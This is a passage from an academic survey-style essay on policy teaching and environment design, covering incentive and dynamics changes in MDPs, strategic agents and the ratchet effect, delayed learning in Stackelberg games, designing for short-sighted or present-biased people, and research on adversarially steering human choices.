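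Rabinovich and colleagues see it as an advantage that one formula balances the teacher's effort against the learner's mistakes. But the formula fixes how much each counts relative to the other, so a teacher who can easily change the environment and cares a great deal about the policy would have to add weights. The formula also leaves out any loss to the learner.

They tested the method on a four-by-four grid of hilly ground. The learner could move in four directions or stay put, and earned 1 for each action that ended in a goal square and −1 for any other. Uphill moves often failed, and downhill moves could carry the learner too far. The learner found the shortest route after four iterations on its own and after three with a teacher guiding it. The teacher then tried to make the learner avoid the centre and follow the edge, which took four iterations. The cumulative cost was 2.15 for helping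 the learner and 7.17 for diverting it.

The modified dynamics in the second task resembled a terrain with a hole in the middle. The learner kept to the edge because it would have had trouble climbing out of the hole. The changes to the transition probabilities were fairly small, averaging 0.058 in the first iteration and 0.036 in the last.

Saving one iteration on a single small grid is weak evidence that the method speeds up learning. The diversion is more interesting, but the teacher would have to keep the hole for good, and the reported cost covers only the learning period. A learner diverted to the edge has the same rewards as before, so it will return to the shortest route once it plans again without the hole. By contrast, a learner that has found the shortest route will keep using it after the teacher restores the original ground, because that route is optimal there.

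Rabinovich and colleagues used a two-by-two grid to teach a circular policy that they say incentives could not induce. The learner was to start in the lower-left square and go up, right, then down to the goal at the lower right. If moves succeed and the principal pays only for states, each square on this path must be worth more than the one before, or the learner would stay put. The goal must therefore be worth more than the upper-left square. Both are next to the lower-left square, so the learner would go straight right instead of up.

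The argument is correct for state payments, which Rabinovich and colleagues say they are comparing their method with. It doesn't apply to payments for actions, since a large enough bonus for going up from the lower-left square would solve the problem. Changing the dynamics has a practical advantage because it can work for a teacher who has no money to offer or cannot see individual actions well enough to reward them. Rabinovich later used the same approach in research on attacks.

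### Redesign for the agent's benefit

Many designers have the same goal as the agent. *Equi-Reward Utility Maximizing Design in Stochastic Environments* (Keren, Pineda and colleagues, 2017) treats this as a special case of environment design, in which the designer looks for the sequence of changes within a budget that most improves the agent's best plan.

The main example is a robot that vacuums a living room. The designer can move furniture or put down high-friction tiles where the robot tends to slip. The effects are not always obvious. Removing a chair may open a shortcut, but it may also let the robot into a corner where it gets stuck.

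Even a short list of possible changes allows many sequences. One method Keren and colleagues propose is to search the most promising designs first, using an estimate that never understates how good a design could become. They get the estimate from a simplified environment, such as one in which actions have no harmful effects. The agent does at least as well there as in the real environment, so when the designer and the agent share a goal, the designer does too.

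Keren and colleagues point out that this guarantee fails in policy teaching. The simplification may change which policy the agent prefers, and the new policy could be worse for the principal. For example, a model that left out the risk of being sent back to School would predict that the child stays at the park whatever the keeper does, so the parents would overlook a change that helps them.

Keren and colleagues solved up to ten small instances of each of six kinds of planning problem. A single change reduced the agent's expected cost in every kind. The smallest reduction was 15 per cent, for the vacuum robot, and the largest was 44 per cent, for a driver who risks flat tyres and benefits from a spare left along the way. With up to three changes, the driver's expected cost fell by 54 per cent. These figures are averages over the instances that the solvers finished in time, and the solvers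 finished none of the vacuum problems with three changes. The reductions also depend on which changes the researchers made available.

In *Efficient Heuristic Search for Optimal Environment Redesign* (2019), Keren, Pineda and colleagues study changes that only add actions. These changes can be made in any order, and they never make the agent worse off because it can ignore the new actions. The designer can therefore estimate the benefit of removing one piece of furniture by calculating the benefit of clearing that whole part of the room, then reuse the result for every other piece there. If clearing the area would hardly help, the designer can skip all of those pieces.

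New options can harm a principal whose interests differ from the agent's. Suppose the only road from School led home, and the town then opened a path to the park. The value of the child's afternoon would rise from 1 to 2 for the child but fall from 2 to −1 for the parents. Such a principal may gain by removing actions. Closing the path is the extreme case of making it unreliable, and it brings the child home at no cost to the parents.

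Designers also remove actions so that agents reveal their goals as early as possible, which is the usual method in goal recognition design (Wayllace, Hou and Yeoh, 2017, *New metrics and algorithms for stochastic goal recognition design problems*). Suppose a child can take two roads home from School, and one of them passes the park. Parents who see the child on that road can't tell whether the child is going home or to the park. If they close that road to children who are going home, they can tell as soon as the child leaves School. *Redesigning stochastic environments for maximized utility* treats goal recognition design and the vacuum robot as two cases of one problem, with independent goals in the first and a shared goal in the second.

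### One designer or two

Operations researchers study a similar problem in which the same party designs a system and then runs it. In *Markov Decision Process Design* (2023), a decision maker first chooses the design with a mixed integer program and then solves the resulting MDP. *A Bi-Objective Markov Decision Process Design approach to redundancy allocation* (2025) counts only three earlier papers in this literature, so it evidently leaves out policy teaching and the work on vacuum robots. The separation makes some sense, because a single decision maker has no one else to persuade and the design only has to make good behaviour possible.

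In *Configurable Markov Decision Processes* (Metelli, Mutti and Restelli, 2018), either the agent or an outside supervisor can adjust the environment's parameters. In *Learn to Change the World* (Lu, Hassibi and colleagues, 2025), the agent has a second set of actions that change how the environment responds to its ordinary actions. The agent chooses both kinds of action to maximize the same long-term reward.

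Ramponi, Metelli and colleagues (2021) return to the case where the two parties' interests conflict. For example, a supermarket owner wants customers to walk past profitable goods, while the customers want to find what they came for. The owner doesn't know the customers' preferences and has to try different layouts. *Learning in Non-Cooperative Configurable Markov Decision Processes* gives two algorithms for choosing among a finite number of layouts. They use the structure of the problem to bound the regret, which is the total value lost compared with using the best layout from the start. After some point, the owner therefore loses almost nothing more, whereas a standard method that treats the layouts as unrelated options has regret that grows without limit.

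*EnvHarness* (2026) gives the designer's job to another AI agent. This designer can block or alter a learning agent's actions, change how the environment responds, filter what the learner sees, or take some steps before the learner starts. It cannot change the reward, because the benchmark defines success. Its instructions are to avoid making tasks unsolvable and to check how often the learner already succeeds before making anything harder. The designer aims to create a useful training signal, so it has no particular target policy.

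### Adjusting the model in small steps

A designer can search through discrete changes, such as where to put furniture, but many changes are a matter of degree. A government can set a tax at any rate, and a park keeper can send children away more or less often. In *Adaptive Model Design for Markov Decision Process*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2022) study a designer who adjusts the rewards, the transition probabilities or both to regulate an agent that ignores its effect on others. They write this as a bilevel program, an optimization problem that contains another one. The designer chooses the parameters, and the agent solves the resulting MDP.

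As with payments, a perfect planner's behaviour changes in jumps. Changing p has no effect on what the child does until p reaches 2/3. At p = 2/3 the child is indifferent, so the designer's problem is ill-defined unless it specifies how the child breaks ties.

Chen and colleagues therefore assume that the agent is more likely to choose better actions but sometimes makes mistakes. In their main case, it takes action a with probability proportional to exp(βQ(s, a)), where a larger β means fewer mistakes. With β = 10, and ignoring the effect of mistakes on the Q values themselves, the child would leave the park about 32 per cent of the time at p = 0.6, half the time at p = 2/3 and 73 per cent of the time at p = 0.8. Because the probability of leaving changes gradually with p, the designer can now see that a slightly stricter keeper helps.

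The policy has a simple derivative with respect to any parameter that the designer controls:

∇π(a|s) = βπ(a|s)∇A(s, a)

where A(s, a) is the advantage of the action, its Q value minus the value of the state. If a change raises an action's advantage, the agent takes that action more often. The designer repeatedly solves the agent's problem, computes how a small change would affect its own objective and takes a step in the best direction.

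Under certain regularity conditions, the gap between the designer's result and the optimum of the smoothed problem shrinks at least as fast as 1/√T after T steps. A small β makes the search more stable but treats the agent as more careless than it may really be, so Chen and colleagues start with a small β and raise it during the search. They tried the method on tax design in a macroeconomic model, among other problems.

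*Incentive Design for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) extends bilevel design to many independent agents whose combined behaviour matters to the leader. It allows each agent to have several optimal policies and assumes that agents choose among them in the leader's favour. Its algorithm converges to a stationary point, where no small change helps, though a large one might. The paper leaves to future work the case where agents choose against the leader.

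In *The Game Changer Problem* (2026), a designer rewrites a game's payoffs, without making side payments, so that the desired outcome is the only equilibrium. The payoffs are restricted to discrete values, so a strict preference has a minimum size and the designer can avoid ties without choosing an arbitrary margin. An efficient algorithm then finds the exact optimum, whereas earlier methods relaxed the strict inequalities and found only approximate solutions.

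## Agents who anticipate the principal's next offer

An agent that knows how the principal learns from its behaviour may change that behaviour, accepting a slightly worse outcome now to get a better offer later. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that assuming the agent is myopic is restrictive when the principal is learning.

Suppose the park is worth r = 1.5 per step to the child and home is worth 1, but the parents know only that r is between 1 and 5. They guess 3 and, leaving out the margin, offer a treat of 2 for each step at home. With a discount factor of 0.5 within the afternoon, the value to the child at School of spending the whole afternoon in one place equals the value of a single step there. Accepting the treat is therefore worth 3 a day and going to the park is worth 1.5, so a myopic child accepts.

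A child that has worked out how its parents reason knows that a refusal will make them conclude that r is at least 3. They will then guess 4 and offer a treat of 3, which makes home worth 4 a day. Let ρ be the child's discount factor from one day to the next. Accepting at once is worth 3/(1 − ρ), while refusing once and then accepting is worth

1.5 + 4ρ/(1 − ρ)

The refusal is worthwhile if ρ is above 0.6. A second refusal would raise the treat only from 3 to 3.5, so it is worthwhile only if ρ is above about 0.83.

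A myopic child with r = 3.5 would also refuse the first offer and accept the second, so the parents can't detect the lie from the child's responses. They end up paying 3 when a little over 0.5 would have been enough.

### The ratchet effect

Economists call a closely related problem the ratchet effect. The standard example is a factory manager in a planned economy. If the manager beats this year's quota, the planners learn what the factory can do and raise next year's quota, so the manager holds output back.

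In the parents' simplest search, the child's only reason to refuse an offer is the hope of a better one. Accepting carries no penalty, because the parents then stop searching. But a search that also tries to save money, like the binary search over goal values, lowers the payment after each success, so the child also loses by revealing that it would have come home for less.

Suppose that the day after the child accepts a treat, the parents cut it by 1 and then keep it at that size. Accepting the treat of 2 gives the child 3 today and 2 a day from tomorrow. Refusing gives it 1.5 today, 4 tomorrow and 3 a day after that. The child then does better by refusing if ρ is above 0.5 instead of 0.6, so trying to save money has made the child more likely to lie. The parents could promise never to cut a treat that the child has accepted, but then they would also have to keep giving an honest child more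 than it needs.

### When the agent fears that the offers will stop

Zhang and Parkes's simple teaching rule requires a patient agent and a teachable target. Zhang, Parkes and Chen later explain why the agent also has something to lose, using a special case with two further conditions. First, the principal has an indicator goal, which is worth 1 if the agent follows the target and 0 otherwise, whatever the intervention costs. Second, the agent prefers any intervention to none. Such an agent may still try to influence the offers, but it doesn't want the principal to give up, because then the offers would end.

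With a margin of 0.1 and a large budget, the parents offer treats of 2.2, 3.3, 3.85 and 4.125 in turn if the child keeps refusing. After a fourth refusal, no value of r up to 5 fits the child's behaviour and the parents stop. A child with ρ above about 0.92 refuses three times and accepts the last offer. It then comes home every day, as the parents wanted, but the treat is nearly six times the 0.7 that would have been enough with the same margin.

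Even an impatient child would end up at home here, because each of these offers is worth more than the park that day. Patience matters when the target is not the agent's best response to today's offer. An example is the park that closes after one step, with r back at 2. The parents needed a treat of more than 1 to bring a myopic child straight home, because a child who visits the park first still collects part of the treat. With a treat of 0.6, going via the park is worth 1.8 and going straight home 1.6.

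Now suppose the parents withdraw the treat for good the first time the child visits the park. The child can have 1.8 today and 1.5 a day afterwards, or 1.6 every day. It comes straight home if ρ is above 2/3. In general, the treat has to exceed

1/(1 + ρ)

which is 1 for a child who ignores tomorrow and approaches 0.5 as the child becomes more patient. The lower figure is the child's opportunity cost, so the threat of withdrawal removes the extra expense of paying for states. A forward-looking agent can therefore be cheaper to teach than a myopic one, if it believes the threat. Parents who want the child home every day lose something by stopping the treats, and a child that expects them to relent has little to fear.

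Teachability is a mild condition, since the myopic case needs it too. The indicator goal is much more restrictive, because it lets the agent take as much of the budget as it can get, which suits only a principal with no other use for the money. It also excludes a principal without a fixed target, because the principal then keeps searching after a success and the agent can't secure an offer by following the policy the offer was meant to induce.

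Non-negative payments nearly satisfy the condition that any intervention is better than none. They never make the agent worse off, but an offer it doesn't collect leaves it no better off either. Changes to the dynamics often violate the condition. With r = 2, a park keeper who sends the child back to School with probability 0.8 reduces the value of its afternoon from 2 to 1.5. A child who keeps trying to stay gets about 1.43.

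If the parents conclude after one such afternoon that the keeper is no use, the child gets its 2 back. The child then gains by being stubborn if ρ is above 1/8. Even if the parents persist for ten afternoons, it gains if ρ is above about 0.81. This child wants its parents to give up, so the more patient it is, the more reason it has to hold out.

### Reacting slowly

Later researchers have dealt with agents that are less patient than the principal. *Learning in Stackelberg Games with Non-myopic Agents* (Haghtalab, Lykouris and colleagues, 2022) studies a principal who plays the same kind of Stackelberg game with an agent for T rounds. The principal doesn't know the agent's payoffs, but the agent knows how the principal learns. The agent maximizes its own discounted payoff over all the rounds. The discount factor can represent a preference for the present or the chance that the agent will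 leave.

Their main tool is to delay the principal's reaction to each response, so that a lie brings no benefit until later, when the agent cares less about it. For example, the parents could keep each offer of a treat unchanged for a fixed number of days and react only to what the child does on the first day. With r = 1.5 again, a child who refuses the treat of 2 on that day loses 1.5 and gains 1 a day once the next offer arrives. If ρ is 0.9, the child gains by lying when each offer lasts up to 18 days, but not when it lasts 19.

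The parents can shorten the block by treating an acceptance on any day as proof that r is at most 3. The child then has to refuse throughout the block to keep up the lie. Blocks of five days are long enough to make a child with ρ = 0.9 honest about this offer. For ρ = 0.99, the parents need blocks of 51 days, compared with 418 if they look only at the first day.

Haghtalab and colleagues prove a general version for payoffs between 0 and 1. Let H = 1/(1 − ρ) be the agent's effective horizon. If the principal's actions depend only on responses at least D rounds old, the agent can gain at most ρᴰ/(1 − ρ) from a lie. It therefore never gives up more than ε in any round if

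D ≥ H log(H/ε)

where the logarithm is natural. For ε = 0.01, this is 70 rounds when ρ is 0.9 and 922 when ρ is 0.99.

Delay doesn't eliminate lies that reduce the agent's payoff by less than ε. An agent that is almost indifferent between two policies loses almost nothing by switching from one to the other, but the principal may lose a great deal. In the original search, one such lie could do the same lasting harm as a planning mistake. The principal therefore has to draw weaker conclusions: if the child refuses a treat of x, the parents can infer only that r is at least 1 + x − ε.

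Haghtalab and colleagues apply this idea to security games, in which a defender spreads limited protection over n targets and an attacker chooses one to attack. A forward-looking attacker might attack a less attractive target now so that the defender protects the wrong one later. Their algorithm, Clinch, tries the centroid of the defences that could still be optimal, much as a principal can guess the centroid of the possible rewards. When the attacker chooses a target, Clinch infers that the best defence protects that target at least as much as the defence it just tried, minus an allowance proportional to ε. The number of trials it needs grows roughly in proportion to n, compared with n³ for the best earlier method.

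A simple way to add delay to an existing learning algorithm is to run D copies in turn, so each acts once every D rounds. This can multiply the regret by D. Batches often work better, because the principal can plan a varied set of trials before seeing the responses. In pricing with unknown demand, regret then grows roughly as √T + H, so the agent's patience adds to the regret instead of multiplying it. In security games, regret grows roughly as n(log T + H).

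These bounds assume that the principal knows ρ and can set the delay to suit it. For pricing and security games, Haghtalab and colleagues also cover a principal who doesn't know ρ. This principal runs several versions of the algorithm with longer and longer delays and combines what the versions learn about the agent. The regret then depends on H multiplicatively.

All of these guarantees weaken as the agent becomes more patient. Once H is as large as T, the bounds no longer rule out a loss in every round. The result of Zhang and colleagues instead requires a patient agent that fears losing future offers. Parents who don't know how patient their child is can't be sure which approach suits the child.

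### Learning to lead

*Learning to Lead* (Wu, Zhong and Yang, 2025) studies a forward-looking agent who has private information and takes hidden actions. In each round, the agent has a private type, drawn independently from a fixed distribution. The principal announces a rule that maps each type the agent might report to a lottery over the principal's actions. The agent reports a type, truthfully or not, and the principal draws an action from the corresponding lottery. The agent then takes an action that the principal can't see.

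The principal observes the report, the outcome and its own reward. It doesn't know the distribution of types, either party's reward function, the number of rounds or the agent's discount factor. The agent knows all of these, as well as the principal's algorithm.

In the reporting step, the agent picks the lottery it likes best from a menu, and the label on that lottery has no fixed meaning. The principal learns from these choices much as the parents learn from where the child goes, even though the step looks like the direct questioning that Zhang and Parkes wanted to avoid.

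Wu and colleagues divide the learning into two stages. In the first, the principal estimates the agent's preferences. Multiplying all of a type's rewards by a positive number or adding a constant to them doesn't change which lottery it chooses, so only the direction of its reward vector matters. When the principal has three possible actions, this direction is an angle on a circle. The principal offers lotteries that lean slightly in different directions, and each type chooses the one closest to its own angle. The principal repeats this test on smaller and smaller sectors of the circle to locate the angles, in a kind of binary search. With more actions, it estimates one coordinate at a time and then matches the coordinates that belong to the same type.

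In the second stage, the principal looks for the menu that gives it the most reward. It is cautious about the agent, so it considers only menus that would make truthful reporting strictly best for the agent under every set of preferences that still seems possible. Among these menus, it chooses the one with the highest reward that the evidence allows. This optimism about its own reward encourages it to try menus that might turn out to be good.

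Both stages use delay. The principal either repeats the current menu or offers the same lottery for every report, so that the agent's report can't affect what it gets. Wu and colleagues show that the agent then sacrifices at most 2Bρ^ℓ/(1 − ρ) by misreporting, where B is a bound on the rewards and ℓ is the delay. The principal doesn't need to know ρ, because the delay grows slowly with the length of the interaction and eventually becomes long enough for any agent that discounts the future.

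For sufficiently large T, the expected regret is at most

C √T (log T)³

where C doesn't depend on T. Ignoring the logarithm, four times as many rounds double the bound on the total loss and halve the average loss per round. According to Wu and colleagues, this is the first algorithm for the setting with a proof that it learns efficiently.

The proof relies on several assumptions:

- There are finitely many types and actions, and every type occurs with positive probability.
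- Rewards are bounded, and each type has a single best response to every action by the principal.
- No type is indifferent between all of the principal's actions, and no two types have the same preferences or exactly opposite ones.
- Some menu gives every type a strict preference for one entry, with room for small errors.

Most of these conditions rule out only coincidences. Finiteness, however, is a serious limit for policy teaching because each possible incentive function counts as a separate action by the principal. With 20 states and only two possible payments in each, there are over a million such functions. The constant C grows exponentially with the size of the problem, and Wu and colleagues cite a proof from a related setting to argue that this is unavoidable.

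The algorithm is also slow. The principal needs about 168,000 rounds to revise its menu 1,000 times in the second stage, and about 118,000 of those rounds go to the first stage. That may be practical for an advertising platform, but parents who made one offer a day would need 460 years. The proof concerns even longer interactions. If n is the number of revisions, the menus have to make truthful reporting better by n⁻⁴⁰, and the delay is about (log n)² rounds. With this margin, the delay guarantees truthful reports from an agent with ρ = 0.9 only when n has more than 160 digits. A less extreme exponent would probably suffice, but we can infer little from the square-root rate about interactions of ordinary length.

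Parents with one child whose tastes never change face a simpler problem. There is only one type, so they can skip the first stage. Each possible treat is an action, and they can compare treats by their results without estimating r, as long as they wait long enough between changes.

Wu and colleagues, like Haghtalab and colleagues, measure regret against the best the principal could do with a myopic agent. Finding the true optimum against a forward-looking agent would require searching over every algorithm the principal might use, which Wu and colleagues consider intractable in most cases. The myopic benchmark can be too low, because the threat of losing the treat can let the principal teach a patient child with less reward than a myopic child would need.

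## People and other imperfect planners

The original examples of policy teaching involve students, children and website visitors, but in the model they are all perfect planners. A child who planned perfectly might turn down treats for weeks to get a better offer, but most real children don't plan that far ahead. Real people often look only a short way ahead, give too much weight to the present or choose erratically. Each of these habits changes how much incentive the principal should offer, and where.

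### How a correct payment goes wrong

Suppose the way home now runs along a dull road, worth 0 to the child, and a child who goes to the park stays there for the afternoon. The park is still worth 2 per step and home 1, with a discount factor of 0.5. From School, going to the park is worth a discounted total of 2, and going home only 0.5. A perfect planner takes the road if the parents promise a little over 3 extra for each step at home, which costs them a little over 1.5 after discounting.

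A child who looks only one step ahead ignores this promise. It compares the road, worth nothing, with the park, worth 2, and goes to the park however large the treat at home is. Parents who keep raising the treat will conclude that the child is devoted to the park, when it never considered the treat. They should instead pay the child for setting out on the road. A little over 2 is enough, and it costs them only a little over 1.

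The treat is worth less than what the child gives up. By the child's own rewards and discount factor, the afternoon is now worth about 1.5 including the treat, down from 2. The proof that a principal must pay at least the agent's opportunity cost assumes that the agent counts everything it loses. Non-negative payments never harm a perfect planner, because it can refuse any offer that would leave it worse off, but they can harm a short-sighted agent.

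With present bias, an incentive that is large enough when the child makes a plan may be too small when it has to act. Suppose the child values a reward t steps away at 1/(1 + t) of its size, and after school it can choose between the park, worth 2 immediately, and going home for a treat worth 3 one step later. At breakfast, four steps before the choice, the park is worth 2/5 = 0.4 to the child and the treat 3/6 = 0.5, so it sincerely promises to come home. At the school gate, the park is worth 2 and the treat 3/2 = 1.5, so it chooses the park. A treat of 2.4 is enough to make the child willing to come home when asked at breakfast, but at the gate the treat must be worth 4. With an ordinary discount factor of 0.5, the treat would have to be worth 4 at both times, and the child would not change its mind between them.

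If a planner makes random errors, getting it to follow the desired policy reliably takes a larger margin, and so a larger incentive. In the original three-state example, the parents offered 1.2 per step at home, which made going home better by 0.1. If the child's choices follow the noisy rule that Chen and colleagues use, with β = 10, it goes home about 73 per cent of the time. Raising that to 95 per cent takes a treat of about 1.6. However, random errors also give a treat of 0.8 some effect. From School, going home is then worth 1.8 and staying at the park for good is worth 2, so a perfect planner would ignore the treat, but the noisy child goes home about one time in eight.

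### Designing for a known bias

Yu and Ho (2022), in *Environment Design for Biased Decision Makers*, put such agents into policy teaching by replacing the constant discount factor with a function d(t), the weight that the agent gives to a reward t steps away. They consider three forms:

- A standard agent has d(t) = γᵗ.
- A short-sighted agent has d(t) = γᵗ up to some number of steps τ, and 0 after that.
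- A present-biased agent has d(t) = 1/(1 + kt), where a larger k means a stronger bias.

The agent's plans can be inconsistent over time. It may expect to take one action later but take a different one when the time comes. The task lasts a fixed number of steps, so the principal can still predict the agent's behaviour by working backwards from the end.

The principal can modify the agent's reward function before the agent starts, at a cost equal to the size of each change, whether it raises or lowers the reward. Or it can use an "action nudge", a non-negative bonus offered at the moment of choice, like a coupon that appears when a shopper opens a certain page. The agent doesn't anticipate nudges, so they don't affect how it values the future.

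Yu and Ho prove that a principal who designs for a standard agent when the agent is short-sighted can get an arbitrarily small fraction of the reward that the right model would have given it. In the dull road example, a principal who spends the whole budget on treats at home gains nothing.

Both design problems are NP-hard in general. For reward modification, Yu and Ho add a little noise to the agent's choices and improve the rewards in small steps, much as Chen and colleagues do. As the noise shrinks, the agent's values in this approximation converge exponentially fast to those in the original problem.

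Nudges are easier to handle because each one requires a fixed incentive, equal to the difference in perceived value between the agent's preferred action and the one the principal wants. The principal then only has to decide which nudges to offer. If its budget applies on average, a linear program can again find the best mixture. The method depends on the agent not expecting the nudges. For example, a shopper who learns that abandoning a full basket produces a coupon will start abandoning baskets to get one.

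Yu and Ho tested both methods, modifying the reward function and nudging, on 1,000 random ten-by-ten grids. The agent had 20 moves and went in its intended direction 70 per cent of the time. At first they gave the agent and the principal the same reward function, so a perfect planner would have needed no help. Short-sightedness and present bias alone reduced the principal's payoff substantially. Both methods recovered some of the loss, and more with a larger budget. Nudges achieved more with the same budget, but the principal has to spend it again for every agent, whereas one modified reward function may work for many. When the agent's rewards were unrelated or opposed to the principal's, the principal generally needed a larger budget.

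They then recruited 300 workers from Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, to play six similar games each. The workers earned bonuses for the rewards they collected but could see only the rewards within one, two or three squares. One group played the original games, another saw modified rewards, and a third saw messages offering a bonus for moving in a certain direction. The budget was large enough to get an agent that fitted the model to make the best decisions.

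| | Original game | Modified rewards | Nudges |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Average gain in points | – | 142.9 | 119.2 |
| Average cost in points | – | 73.7 | 50.3 |
| Moves predicted by the short-sighted model | 53.8% | 54.2% | 68.7% |
| Moves predicted by the standard model | 33.2% | 36.9% | 45.9% |

After subtracting the cost, both interventions gained about 69 points. A principal who assumed the workers planned perfectly would have left the games unchanged, since both sides wanted the same thing, and would have gained nothing. The short-sighted model predicts people's moves much better than the standard one, though it still gets almost half of them wrong in the original games. The high figure for nudges may partly reflect the information a bonus conveys, because a worker offered a bonus for going left can infer that left is probably a good idea.

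Yu and Ho created the short-sightedness in this experiment by hiding the distant rewards. The results therefore concern people who lack information, but people who can see all the rewards may also fail to plan for them.

### Rewards that do the planning

*Cognitive prostheses for goal achievement* (Lieder, Chen, Krueger and Griffiths, 2019) studied people who had the information they needed but planned badly. The designer's target policy is the plan that is best by people's own standards, and the designer adds rewards that make this plan easy to find.

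The method starts by solving the person's decision problem to get V*, the value of each state under the best plan. It then adds a "pseudo-reward" to each move from s to s′:

f(s, s′) = γV*(s′) − V*(s)

The move now carries its original reward plus the change in the person's long-term prospects. If r is the original reward, the expected total is

r(s, a) + γ Σ P(s, a, s′) V*(s′) − V*(s)

The first two terms are the Q value of the action under the best plan. The total is therefore zero for the best action and negative for any other, so a person who looks only at the immediate number will choose correctly. The additions are a form of potential-based shaping, so they don't change what a perfect planner does.

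Suppose a party makes each step at home worth 5 to the child, while the dull road is still worth nothing. Counting future rewards, home is now worth 10, the road 5 and the park 4. From School, taking the road is worth 2.5 and going to the park is worth 2, but a child who looks only one step ahead still chooses the park. The pseudo-reward is 0.5 × 5 − 2.5 = 0 for taking the road and 0.5 × 4 − 2.5 = −0.5 for going to the park. Adding the same positive constant to both can make them look like prizes instead of fines without changing which is larger.

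In the first experiment, 186 people routed an aeroplane between six cities for profit, and the best route required them to accept a large loss along the way. Participants could see all the flights and their profits. Without help, the median participant lost 18.75 points per round. When the pseudo-rewards were added to the displayed profits, the median participant gained 5 points, measured by the original profits. Pseudo-rewards based on a rough estimate of V* also helped significantly, but less.

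A simpler scheme gave 50 points for every flight that brought the plane closer to the most profitable city, but it produced no significant improvement. The scheme had no penalty for moving away from that city, and it made a bad short cut look better than the best route, so even a perfect planner following it would have chosen the wrong route.

The second experiment, with 316 people, tested how to present the pseudo-rewards. Adding them directly to the displayed dollar amounts raised the median result from a loss of $0.73 per round to a gain of $0.42. Stars that represented the sum of reward and pseudo-reward did about as well, with a median gain of $0.17. But when the stars showed only the pseudo-reward, so that people had to add it to the dollars themselves, the median was a loss of $0.50, which was not significantly better than no help. In the founding model, agents add payments to their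 own rewards, but these participants apparently didn't, even though Lieder and colleagues had told them that the best flight was the one with the highest sum.

The other two experiments used an online to-do list. In one, 111 people had ten days to complete five writing assignments and would earn $20 only if they finished all of them. Among people who saw points or virtual dollars computed from the value function, 85 per cent finished all five, compared with 56 per cent of those who saw equal points for every task or no points. Equal points did not help. Most of the benefit came from getting people to start, since about 95 per cent of those who completed one assignment went on to complete the rest.

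In the last experiment, people could work on a project worth $20, an equally laborious one worth $1, both or neither. About 33 per cent worked on the $1 project without points, 42 per cent when the points reflected only the length of each task, and 11 per cent with the computed points. Completion of the $20 project rose from 35 to 42 per cent, but not by a statistically significant amount. The computed points clearly steered people away from the less valuable work, but only the earlier experiment, which had fewer than 30 people in each condition, provides evidence that they helped people complete more of the valuable work.

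Lieder and colleagues also note that people used to these rewards might plan less well without them, because people adjust how far ahead they plan to suit their surroundings. A preliminary follow-up found no sign of this when the environment stayed the same, but nobody had yet tested new environments.

### Steering people against their interests

A designer who can predict people's mistakes can also exploit those mistakes. Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020), in *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*, built a general method for doing so. They first trained a neural network to predict people's choices in a task from their earlier choices and rewards. They then trained a second program, the adversary, by having it interact with this network, and tested it on real people.

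In the first task, people repeatedly chose between two squares, and some choices earned a cent. Before each choice, the adversary decided which squares would pay, and it had to assign exactly 25 rewards to each square over the session. It nevertheless got 157 people to choose its target square 70 per cent of the time. In simulations, it assigned the target's rewards when people were likely to choose that square, and used up the other square's rewards when people were unlikely to choose it.

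This adversary never gives extra reward for the target choice. The people didn't know the reward schedule and had to learn from what they happened to see, so the adversary could steer them through the timing of rewards alone.

The adversary still needed an accurate model of its victims. Q-learning is a simple algorithm that updates the estimated value of each action after every reward. An adversary trained on Q-learning achieved 73 per cent against Q-learners but only 58 per cent against the simulated humans. The adversary trained for humans achieved 55 per cent against Q-learners.

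In a second task, people had to press a key for common symbols and hold back for rare ones. Rearranging the same symbols raised average errors from 9.5 to 11.7 in 350 trials. The third task was an investment game of ten rounds. Each round, a person received 20 units and could give some to a trustee. The experimenters tripled the gift, and the trustee chose how much to return. An adversary trained to maximize its own earnings played the trustee. It repaid generously at first to win trust, then cut repayments sharply and returned nothing in the last round. It earned significantly more than a trustee that repaid at random.

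Dezfouli and colleagues also trained a trustee to equalize both players' earnings, and it reduced the gap. They used the same method and changed only the goal. The method's main technical weakness is that the predictive model is trained on ordinary play, while the adversary may push people into situations where the model predicts poorly.

The task with two squares came from a competition to compare quantitative models of choice with qualitative psychological principles, which Dan and Loewenstein announced in *From choice architecture to choice engineering* (2019). They asked for reward schedules that would bias people's choices as much as possible over 100 trials, with 25 rewards for each option. With Ori Plonsky, they reported in *Behavior engineering using quantitative reinforcement learning models* (2025) that a schedule designed with a quantitative model worked best. Technion UK (2025)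 describes the result as a victory for mathematical models over psychological intuition.

Another entry, described in *Using an algorithmic approach to shape human decision making*, complicates that conclusion. Its designers based the algorithm on the qualitative idea that people are drawn to regular patterns even when the pattern has no extra value. One option paid out in an easy-to-follow sequence, and people chose it twice as often as the other, although this was relatively disadvantageous to them. The designers explain in Springer Nature Communities' *Behind RaCaS* that the gaps between rewards grew as a person stuck with the favoured option, and that the pattern temporarily broke down if the person tried the other one. The paper reports that this algorithm beat all other contenders, so both camps claim to have won the same contest. The explanation may be that this algorithm reacted to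 each person's choices, whereas the contest also allowed schedules fixed in advance.

If people value regularity for its own sake, a model that contains only the rewards will misrepresent their preferences. A parent might find that a small, predictable treat works better than a larger, irregular one. The founding model can represent this only if regularity is part of the child's reward.

### From laboratory tasks to homework

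The writing assignments are most like Zhang and Parkes's example of a teacher giving gold stars, because they took effort over several days and people were free to stop. But the participants were adults working for money, and the $20 bonus gave them a goal whose value the experimenters knew. The choice between two squares resembles a website deciding what to show next, but participants had no reason to prefer either square beforehand, whereas in policy teaching the agent already has preferences, like the child who likes the park.

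These experiments therefore support the claim that carefully computed incentives can change what people do. They are weaker evidence that a principal can learn people's private rewards by watching how they respond. Lieder and colleagues estimated how unpleasant the writing tasks were by asking people in a preliminary study, the kind of questioning Zhang and Parkes hoped to avoid. Yu and Ho combined their method with inverse reinforcement learning for agents whose rewards and biases are both unknown, but tested the combination only in simulations.

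Learning both an agent's reward and how far ahead it plans is harder than learning the reward alone. A child who ignores a large treat at home may love the park or may not be looking that far ahead, and no further treat at home will distinguish the two. A treat on the road can, because a short-sighted child accepts one worth a little over 2, while a perfect planner who cares enough about the park refuses it.

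Other researchers who design environments for people have also stopped assuming that people plan perfectly. *Goal Recognition Design for General Behavioral Agents using Machine Learning* (2024) criticizes earlier work on revealing agents' goals for assuming near-optimal decisions, since people systematically depart from them. Nofshin (2025), in *Human Models for Planning Behavioral Interventions with Reinforcement Learning*, uses small, interpretable models of why a person falls short of a long-term goal, so that an AI system can learn which interventions suit that person before they lose interest. Few people would sit through the 330 offers that the founding method may need in the worst case.

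## Contracts when the agent's actions are hidden

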